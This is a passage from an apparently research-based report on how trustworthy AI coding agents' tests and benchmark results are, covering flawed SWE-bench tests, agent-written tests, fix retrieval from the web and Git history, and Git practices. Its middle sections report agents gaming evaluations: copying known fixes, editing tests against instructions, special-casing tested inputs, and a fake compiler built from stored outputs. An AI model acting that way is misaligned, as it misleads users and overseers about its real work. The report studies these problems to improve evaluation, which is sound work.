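In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check its behavior.

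In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description did not request. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no such flaws, about 16% of the tasks in Verified would still be flawed.

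Overly strict tests mainly change what a failure means. Suppose, as before, that 65% of patches are correct and wrong ones pass 20% of the time, but correct ones now pass only half the time. Then 82% of the patches that pass are correct, compared with 90% before, and so are more than half of those that fail.

Such tests also make some passes suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the pass is partly evidence of what the model had seen in training.

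### How good agents' own tests are

Outside benchmarks, agents often write the tests themselves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how well such tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. Twelve combinations of model and scaffold wrote tests for 619 tasks, and the researchers ran these tests on about 82,600 patches that coding agents had produced. A patch counted as correct if it passed the task's official tests, as about a third did. The table gives the results for four of the models:

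| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with every result right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 5.5% |

For the last column, the tests also had to fail on the original code and pass on the human fix. The differences between the top three models in that column could be due to chance.

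A correct patch was about 4.7 times as likely as a wrong one to pass Claude Opus 5's tests, almost the same ratio as for the better tests in the illustrative example. A pass would therefore again raise the chance that a patch is correct from 65% to about 90%. However, a third of all correct patches fail these tests, and an agent that trusts them may spend time trying to fix code that already works.

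That ratio may not hold for an agent's tests of its own work. The patches in this experiment came from many agents, so they were less likely than an agent's own patches to share the test writer's misreadings. The researchers also removed tasks where the models could easily write a test that reproduced the bug, so results on ordinary tasks may be better.

A reasonable test can still accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, as a task from the web server Caddy shows. The server would not start if a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the human fix, which is the usual standard for a good reproduction test. But the test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do. It also required an error if the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. The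 test accepted 49% of the correct patches and rejected 66% of the wrong ones, so a pass was only weak evidence that a patch was correct. The issue does not mention the order of the addresses, so some of the disagreement may be due to a flaw in the official tests.

### Telling an agent how to test

Naming a better technique does little to improve an agent's tests. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write software in Codex for Zstd, a data compression format. According to Luu's earlier post about the same task, the agents had the format's official specification but no internet access, and they could not see the tests used to grade the result.

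The experiment compared 26 prompts. One gave no advice on testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as property-based testing or particular software for writing formal proofs. Each prompt had 80 runs at a medium reasoning setting and 80 at an extra-high one. The main measure was the share of runs in which the program passed every hidden test.

No prompt did much better than the rest, and the prompt with no advice scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, which Luu attributes to chance. Agents told to write tests before code wrote twice as many tests as usual but did worse than average. At the extra-high setting, agents generally got their own tests to pass, whether or not the program was correct.

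Many of these tests used inputs that could not reveal the fault. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, and a program might mix up their order. Some agents tested this feature with four identical streams, so any order gave the right answer. Other agents' code had to read a sequence of bits backward, but they tested it on a palindrome, which is the same in both directions.

Some agents also made an arithmetic mistake when combining two bytes of data. The first line below is correct and the second is wrong:

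```rust
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

The `|` operator combines the binary digits of two numbers without carrying, so it gives the same result as addition only when the numbers have no 1 in the same position. If the first byte is 5 and the second is 0, the correct line and the faulty line both give 32,517. Any test with a second byte of 0 would therefore pass on either version. If the second byte is 1, the correct result is 32,773, but the faulty line still gives 32,517. Agents told to use automated solvers sometimes proved properties of this calculation but then wrote the faulty line.

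Luu found that none of the 160 runs told to use differential testing produced two full versions of the program to compare. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, the agents tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both. When fuzzing, which means testing a program with random inputs, most agents sent random bytes that the program rejected immediately. Only 10 of 160 runs generated random inputs with the structure of real Zstd data, and half of those found real bugs.

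A short set of instructions that Luu wrote scored highest. They told the agent to list likely misreadings of the specification and, for each one, choose an input for which the right and wrong readings would give different results. Testing on such inputs makes wrong programs fail more often. The instructions did not always work, though. One agent identified the reversed bits as a risk but tested them on a palindrome, which is the same in either direction.

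Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking and did not publish the full experimental details. The results come mainly from one model and one task, although a smaller comparison using IMAP, an email protocol, gave similar ones. Both tests show what happens when someone names a technique and leaves the agent to apply it alone. In Luu's experience, agents test much better when a person first sets up a sensible structure and corrects them along the way.

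### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass the tests even if the project would not accept it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The projects were scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

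They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divides the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark's tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

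The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons make a patch wrong as the Bayesian calculation defines it. How often the maintainers gave each reason varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

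The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one issue. OpenAI's audit deliberately looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, which may explain why the two results seem at odds.

METR does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise after feedback, whereas human developers usually go through several rounds of review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

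The review also differed from normal practice in that the maintainers had no continuous integration to run tests or check formatting, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. They agreed to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept. The study covers 95 tasks and one scaffold, and all five models are now out of date. METR found some evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's, but considers this much less certain than the gap itself.

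### Faults that tests tend to miss

When an agent misreads a request, writing more tests rarely helps. Luu's agents wrote twice as many tests at the medium setting when told to use Rust's built-in test framework, but their programs were correct no more often. Many of the tests in failed runs either skipped an important behavior or treated the wrong result as the expected one.

Untested inputs are a problem even when everyone agrees on the requirement. The seaborn test checked missing data, and the Django test checked that the password reached the other program, but each used an example that was too easy. A reviewer can look for such examples, without reading the whole patch, by asking whether a plausible wrong version would have passed the same test.

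Security faults are harder to find this way because an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a shop's search box inserts whatever a customer types into a database command. A test that searches for "mug" passes, but an attacker could enter text that the database treats as a new command and read other customers' orders. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the harm from a bug in such software can far exceed the benefit of a correct patch. In the illustrative example, the patches that pass the better tests include about nine correct ones for every wrong one. Merging them all without review would do more harm than good if the harm from a wrong patch were more than about nine times the benefit of a correct one.

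Ordinary tests show almost nothing about maintainability, because a clear function and a convoluted one get the same result if they behave identically. An earlier study by METR (2025) found that agents working on 18 real tasks often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because of its formatting, general quality or lack of tests. Linters can catch some of these problems, such as inconsistent formatting. A reviewer who knows the code is usually needed to judge whether a change duplicates something the project already has or will make the next change harder.

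## When an agent passes a benchmark without solving the task

An agent can also pass a benchmark through fix retrieval, which means using a solution that somebody else wrote. Every SWE-bench task has an existing fix, often a public one, and an agent with tools for searching the project's history or the web can find it. The patch may be good, but passing this way does not show that the agent could fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

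This also distorts comparisons between agents with and without a tool. If an agent solves more tasks when it can read the project's history, the history may have helped it understand the code or given it the answer.

### How the answer comes within reach

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run of Claude Code with web search on, the default setting. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests and fetched the original patch with the last one. Eleven turns later it submitted a fix that passed the tests, and it named the page it had used in its work report. Bug descriptions often contain an issue number or a function name, which is usually enough to find the known fix in one search. Turning off the search tool does not fully prevent this, because an agent with a terminal may still be able to reach the internet.

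The repository can also contain the answer. To build a task, benchmark developers usually copy a whole project and return its files to their state before a bug was fixed. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), this does not delete the later commits, which stay in Git's storage until someone purges them. An agent that reads the history to find out why a line exists may come across the fix.

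NIST, the US standards agency, gives examples of both routes. In one, blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

### Cursor's audit

In June 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding agent, measured how often agents retrieve fixes in this way (MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). It had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at the model's maximum effort setting (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

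In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history.

An ordinary check can prompt an agent to look for an existing solution. On a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq. The copy of jq on its machine already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and was then more inclined to look for the solution.

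Cursor then closed both routes by replacing each project's history with a single commit and blocking network access except to sites that distribute software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point.

Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's score with both routes open, or about 55 of its 87 points, but closing those routes lowered the score by only 14 points. If the change did not affect its other results, the model could have solved about three quarters of those tasks without the known fix. Dan and colleagues report a similar proportion on SWE-Bench Pro, where a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed and still passed 237 of them after they blocked the site. The drop in score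 is therefore a better estimate of how much retrieval inflates a result than the share of points from retrieved fixes, although blocking the web also removes documentation that an agent could legitimately use.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells an agent and has its own benchmark, based on private code, which looks better if public benchmarks are unreliable. But its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, a result the company would not have wanted.

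The size of the gap also depends on the setup. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at maximum effort but 3.8 at high effort, and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 at its extra-high setting. Agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when prompted to work without stopping. Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers began removing later commits.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on the logic of video games, found the same pattern when it compared runs with the network open and closed. With the network open, four of the five agent configurations retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than they did with it closed.

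### Closing only the history

Two other studies kept the network closed and changed only the repository's history, which isolates the effect of the history. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual before and after deleting the later commits. No model scored higher after the deletion. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran only once under each condition, so Qwen's loss, which amounts to six tasks, could be due to chance.

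In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on SWE-bench Pro with five runs per task. Only three of the 13 models in their main comparison lost more than about one point. Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3. In about 4% to 5% of the tasks, these three models opened the exact commit containing the fix and then passed. This count doesn't include agents that found the same change elsewhere in the history.

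Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points here but less than one in Cursor's comparison. The two teams used different scaffolds and prompts, which may explain the difference. MIRI cites a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode. How often a model cheats on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another.

Gupta and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have to read the history. They told four Qwen models to look up the past changes to every file before editing it, and to search the history for each function or variable that the issue named. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks each model resolved:

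| Model | Later commits removed | Later commits present | Later commits present, with instructions to read history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.4% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.7% | 51.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.2% | 46.7% | 48.9% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the gain in the last two columns to leaked fixes, so the scores alone don't show that reading history makes agents much better at fixing bugs. For Qwen3.6 27B, they estimate that leaks contributed to 2.6 percentage points of the score without the instructions and 23.1 with them. They did not give agents the same instructions after removing the later commits, so the experiment cannot show how much the older history helped.

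### Newer models and sealed environments

Cursor concluded that retrieval is more common among newer models. A later audit by Scale AI found that this trend had reversed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A run counted as a violation only if the record showed a specific shortcut, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. Two researchers labeled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

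On 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that several Anthropic models had passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. For the newer Fable 5.1, it was 11% of 36 tasks. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The decline was mostly because agents stopped taking fixes from the history.

A model that stops taking shortcuts may fail some tasks it would otherwise have passed, and those tasks are then no longer counted. This explains little of the decline for Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the same 36 tasks. However, Luo and colleagues do not attribute the decline to better-behaved models, because the runs did not all have the same access to the history and the web.

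Agents still look for an existing fix when access to it is blocked. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg (a video tool) and LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers), with no network access and no later commits. Nearly every model searched for the fix, first in the commit history and then, in some cases, across the rest of the machine. The searches were more common on harder tasks.

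Some of these searches may not have been attempts to cheat. Gui counted looking through installed software as an attempt to cheat, but concedes that it was ordinary engineering on one task, which involved a build problem. The agents could read the code but not change it, and being unable to try out a fix may have made them more likely to search.

Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no such searches, and Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have this problem. But in Cursor's audit, the same model retrieved most of its successful fixes when it had web access, which suggests that the problem remains.

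*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports an experiment on three open-weight models in which telling agents to build original solutions sharply reduced these shortcuts and had little effect on their ability to solve tasks. The paper presents such instructions as an addition to a sealed environment, not a substitute for one.

### The revised versions of SWE-Bench Pro

A corrected benchmark has to address leaked answers, which raise scores, and weak or unfair grading tests, which can raise or lower them. SWE-Bench Pro V2, by Dan and colleagues, addresses both. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. When they changed a task description, a second engineer who had not seen the original fix had to solve the task from the new text. They kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

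In V2, agents can connect only to the model they run on, and the history no longer contains the fixes. The graders also apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project. Some agents that could not download a missing software component fabricated one outside their patch, so their work passed on the machine they had used but failed in the fresh copy.

The table shows how some of the models performed on the full set and on 51 hard tasks, which Dan and colleagues chose partly because several models had failed them:

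| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Gupta and colleagues measured 79.5% for Opus 5 on the original version in a different scaffold, even though the later commits were still available. Removing the leaks cannot have raised the score, so much of the difference probably comes from the repairs. In one task, the agent had to work out the names of installed Mac applications. The hidden test required "Sample", but the description led agents to answer "Sample.app", and none of the tested configurations passed. After the engineers added to the description that the ".app" ending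 should be removed, all five systems shown in the comparison solved the task.

Dan and colleagues also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified (2026), a revision by another team. It blocks websites that host code, hides leftover test files and refines 102 tasks, mostly in response to reported problems. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes, a split far too uneven to be chance. Blocking a list of sites is a weaker safeguard than V2's rule, because the answer may also be on an unlisted site.

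Neither version can stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in training.

### Fitting the work to visible tests

When a task is new, the agent has no existing fix to retrieve, but it can usually see some of the tests and can aim to pass them instead of doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. For example, if the task was to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, a changed test might require the function to classify 7 as not prime.

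Zhong and colleagues call the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes its cheating rate. The prompt told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong, so an agent that followed these instructions would have a cheating rate of zero.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value. When the researchers instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions, while others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case. On short programming problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9%.

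When a test expects a single wrong value, an agent that passes it hasn't clearly cheated, because in real projects a test sometimes states what people want more precisely than the description does. That excuse doesn't apply when two tests contradict each other, because no honest program can pass both.

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating:

- **Hiding the tests** brought the rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.
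- **Making the tests read-only** preserved performance on the original tasks. It worked well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but did not stop agents from writing code that treated a tested input as a special case.
- **Letting the agent stop and ask for human help** lowered GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1.
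- **Stricter instructions** reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

An agent that keeps failing a test has more reason to look for a way around it. Averaged across the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, while raising the pass rate on ordinary ones from 80% to 83%.

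Reviewing models are only a partial safeguard. They detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code was more complex. All these figures are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the eight that Zhong and colleagues tested.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, published in May 2026, used tasks that an honest agent can complete. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, without adding any requirements. The main measure is a simple difference:

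`gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed`

For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. In one case, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts could not share information. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

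Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the gap was larger for weaker models and tended to increase with program length. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of the runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs had large gaps and some long ones did not.

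In the most extreme case, Codex wrote a fake C compiler that looked up the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a stored table instead of compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run chose the fake one because it had the higher visible score.

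Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but the term does not fit much of what they found. Deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from missed edge cases or features that did not work together, and an agent can make both mistakes while trying to meet the specification. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is also consistent with ordinary mistakes. Either way, the user gets a program that passes the visible tests but does not work.

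Hidden tests exposed the problem in this experiment but did not prevent it, and showing agents more tests did not reliably help. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. It barely changed on several other tasks.

### When looking up a fix is legitimate

Outside a benchmark, a developer who finds an existing fix for a bug has done the job. That fix may be safer than a new one, because the project's maintainers have reviewed it and other people have used it. The agent that fetched the original patch and named its source would have served a real user well.

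Jain therefore does not recommend removing the web and the history from every evaluation. A test of how well an agent uses everything around a project should allow broad access, but a test of whether it can repair a bug by itself has to keep the known fix out of reach. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* similarly recommends keeping web tools off in benchmarks of old bugs unless the benchmark is meant to measure tool use.

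Researchers differ on what counts as cheating. Gui treats routine reading of the full history as honest even if it reveals a later fix, and also treats a fix the model remembers from training as honest. Cursor's auditor checked whether the agent had retrieved the known answer, while Luo and colleagues also required evidence of intent. Their percentages therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

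Some of this behavior would also be a problem in real work. Gui notes that on a developer's own computer, a search across the whole machine could reach other projects and stored passwords. Code that recognizes the test inputs leaves the user with a broken program, whereas a copied fix may solve the problem. An agent that copies a fix should still name the source in its work report so the user can check the license and whether the fix suits the installed version.

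## What version control adds and where it fails

In a benchmark, a project's history can leak the fix. In ordinary work, a coding agent can use version control in four ways, which bear on different questions of trustworthiness:

| Use | Typical Git commands | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the present state | `git status`, `git diff` | Changing and testing the right code, and describing the changes accurately |
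| Isolating work | `git switch -c`, `git worktree add` | Letting someone else check the agent's changes separately from other work |
| Returning to an earlier state | `git restore`, `git revert` | Undoing mistakes, during the task or after it |
| Learning from past changes | `git log`, `git blame` | Writing a correct patch |

### Seeing the present state

Agents often fail because they don't check their assumptions about their environment. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks by seven models, mostly from 2025. In 30.7% of these runs, the decisive error was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

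In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6, it ran a useful check by asking Git for the current branch, but again got no output. It ignored the missing branch name and built every page in the wrong folder. Git didn't report that the folder was not a repository until step 23, when the agent tried to add the pages to a commit.

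An outdated branch is harder to notice, because the code on it works. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to fix how its code parses the price "1,200.50". The agent starts from a copy of the `main` branch that it last updated on Monday. On Tuesday, a colleague copied the price parser, including the bug, into a new file, `money.py`, and switched the checkout page to it. The old `parse_price` function remained because an import script still used it.

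The agent changes `parse_price` to remove commas. Its tests pass because they call that function directly. The patch merges without a conflict because the colleague did not touch the old function. The agent reports that it has fixed the bug, but the shop still sells a 1,200-dollar item for one dollar.

Even `git status` can give false reassurance here, because it compares the branch with the last downloaded copy of the shared version. The agent first has to run `git fetch`, which downloads the newer commits (output shortened):

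```
$ git status
On branch main
Your branch is up to date with 'origin/main'.

$ git fetch
$ git status
On branch main
Your branch is behind 'origin/main' by 12 commits.
```

The command `git log main..origin/main` would then list the 12 missing commits, including the one that moved the parser. An end-to-end test of the checkout page on the updated code would show that the bug is still there. But Git does not record which branch the user meant. If the shop maintains last year's release on a separate branch, a fix made on that branch can pass every test without reaching customers.

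Git also helps a reviewer check the work report. Every commit has a hash, an identifier computed from its contents and history. If the report gives the hash, a reviewer can rerun the tests on exactly the files in that commit. But a commit does not prove that the agent ran any tests.

### Isolating work on a branch

The coding assistant KISS Sorcar isolates each task in a new branch and a worktree, which is a second working folder attached to the same repository (*KISS Sorcar*, 2026). It copies any unfinished changes by the user into the worktree and commits them as a baseline. The agent therefore starts from the user's current code without changing the user's folder, and the final diff contains only the agent's changes.

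Isolating agents' work postpones the problem of combining it. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79% of 33,596 pull requests by agents were open at the same time as another pull request by an agent in the same repository. They then tried to merge one such pair per repository. Git reported conflicts in 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of the pairs from different agents. The second figure comes from only 115 pairs, and projects that use several agents may differ in other ways.

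Larger changes cause merge conflicts more often. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their target branches and found conflicts in 27.7%. The rate was about 10% for pull requests that typically changed two lines and nearly 30% for those that typically changed about 25. The sample contains only pull requests that were still open or that developers had closed without merging, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower.

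These conflicts are at least visible, because Git stops and marks the lines it cannot combine. Two patches can also merge cleanly and produce a faulty program. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example in which one agent speeds up a price service by keeping recent prices in a cache, a temporary store. It makes the existing update function clear the cached price. Another agent, starting from the same code, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes directly to the database. Each patch works alone, but together they do this:

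| Event | Price in database | Price in cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looks up the item | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The shop updates many prices at once | 80 | 100 | |
| Another customer looks up the item | 80 | 100 | 100 |

To measure such failures, the researchers counted tests that passed with each patch alone but failed with both. These failures occurred in only one of 834 runs on pairs of real Django pull requests. They occurred in 105 of 108 runs with GPT-5.5 on tasks built to provoke the problem, in which one patch changed a Django function that the other used. A short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

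Neither rate applies to everyday parallel work. The real pull requests had already been reviewed, which may have removed such problems, and the artificial tasks made a clash almost certain. Rerunning the tests after merging is the practical remedy, but a test reveals the stale price only if it does a bulk update between two lookups.

Leaving the conflicts to a model is also risky. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reports that models matched the developer's own solution in about 55% of cases. This is a lower bound, because the model that judged the matches missed about a third of them. It also accepted four of five solutions that were not valid code, which a compiler would have rejected.

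In *Merge-Bench* (2026), the more confident models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, correctly resolved 51% to 63% of conflicts and left 3% to 21% open. Each therefore gave some other answer in at least 16% of cases. *Merge-Bench* treats a wrong resolution as worse than an open conflict because somebody then has to discover a problem that Git had already marked.

### Returning to an earlier state

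An agent that can undo a failed attempt may try riskier ideas and still end up with a clean patch. Whether this helps depends on how the agent goes back. He and Roy (2026), in *SWE-Adept*, built a system in which one agent finds the code to change and another repairs it. The repairing agent can try several possible fixes, each on its own branch, and saves a checkpoint after every step. The table shows resolve rates with Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over two runs:

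| Setup | SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 66.0% | 39.5% |
| SWE-agent, told to use raw Git commands | 67.0% | 37.0% |
| SWE-Adept with raw Git commands | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| SWE-Adept with its own Git tool | 71.3% | 45.0% |

To go back to an earlier commit with raw commands, the agent has to set aside its unfinished edits, find the commit's hash, check out that commit and start a new branch from it. If it picks the wrong hash, it may lose good work or keep a bad edit. If it doesn't create the branch, its next commits belong to no branch and are easy to lose.

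Longer tasks involve more of these operations and more checkpoints, and the record of which hash belongs to which step gets further back in the conversation as it grows. If an agent handles each operation correctly 98% of the time, it has a 90% chance of getting through five without a mistake, but only a 55% chance of getting through 30.

SWE-Adept's tool combines the operations into one command with built-in error handling. The agent names the attempt and the step it wants to return to, and the tool looks up the hash in a separate memory. He and Roy credit the error handling and this memory for the improvement. Their comparison removes the two together, so it does not show how much each contributes. The loss with raw commands on Pro is only five tasks, which could be due to chance.

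In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain. Their system restores the agent's conversation along with the project's files and adds a summary of what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

In one task, a smaller version of the model had to repair a library and catalog a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged. A wrong setting made the catalog program overwrite the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that could only continue from there tried to recreate the six files and never matched the originals. Another started over 26 times, recovering the files but losing its finished repairs each time. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

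A rollback has to restore both the files and the conversation. Restoring only the conversation left the agent working in a project that no longer matched its record of events, and success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that could not roll back at all.

The main result also depended on an external checking program, which reported the first requirement the agent had not met after each submission. Without such a reliable sign that something is wrong, an agent working alone may never learn that it should go back. The gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of terminal tasks that the researchers ran with the same stopping rule.

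### Commits that a reviewer can follow and undo

After a merge, developers usually undo a change by reverting its commit. This works well only if the commit contains one complete change. Agents often deliver a whole session's work as a single patch, so *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether agents can divide such a patch into sensible commits.

The researchers took 800 series of consecutive commits, each by a single developer, from ten Python projects and combined each series into one patch. The agent had to sort each patch's hunks, which are continuous blocks of changed lines, into an ordered list of commits. Half of the patches had 12 or more hunks.

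One patch combined a fix for a timeout bug, a reorganization of other code and the details of a new release. The timeout fix and the reorganization changed the same file, and the timeout fix also changed a file of type definitions and a test. If an agent makes one commit per file, reverting the reorganization also removes part of the timeout fix and leaves the rest.

Nearly all the proposed histories could be applied in order without conflicts, but this says little about whether the groups make sense. The researchers therefore compared them with the developers' own commits using the adjusted Rand index:

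`ARI = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index)`

The index counts the pairs of hunks that both the agent and the developer put in the same commit, adjusted for chance so that random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 0.46 and GLM-5 in Claude Code scored 0.43. Two other models in Claude Code scored 0.31 and 0.29, below the 0.34 for making one commit per file.

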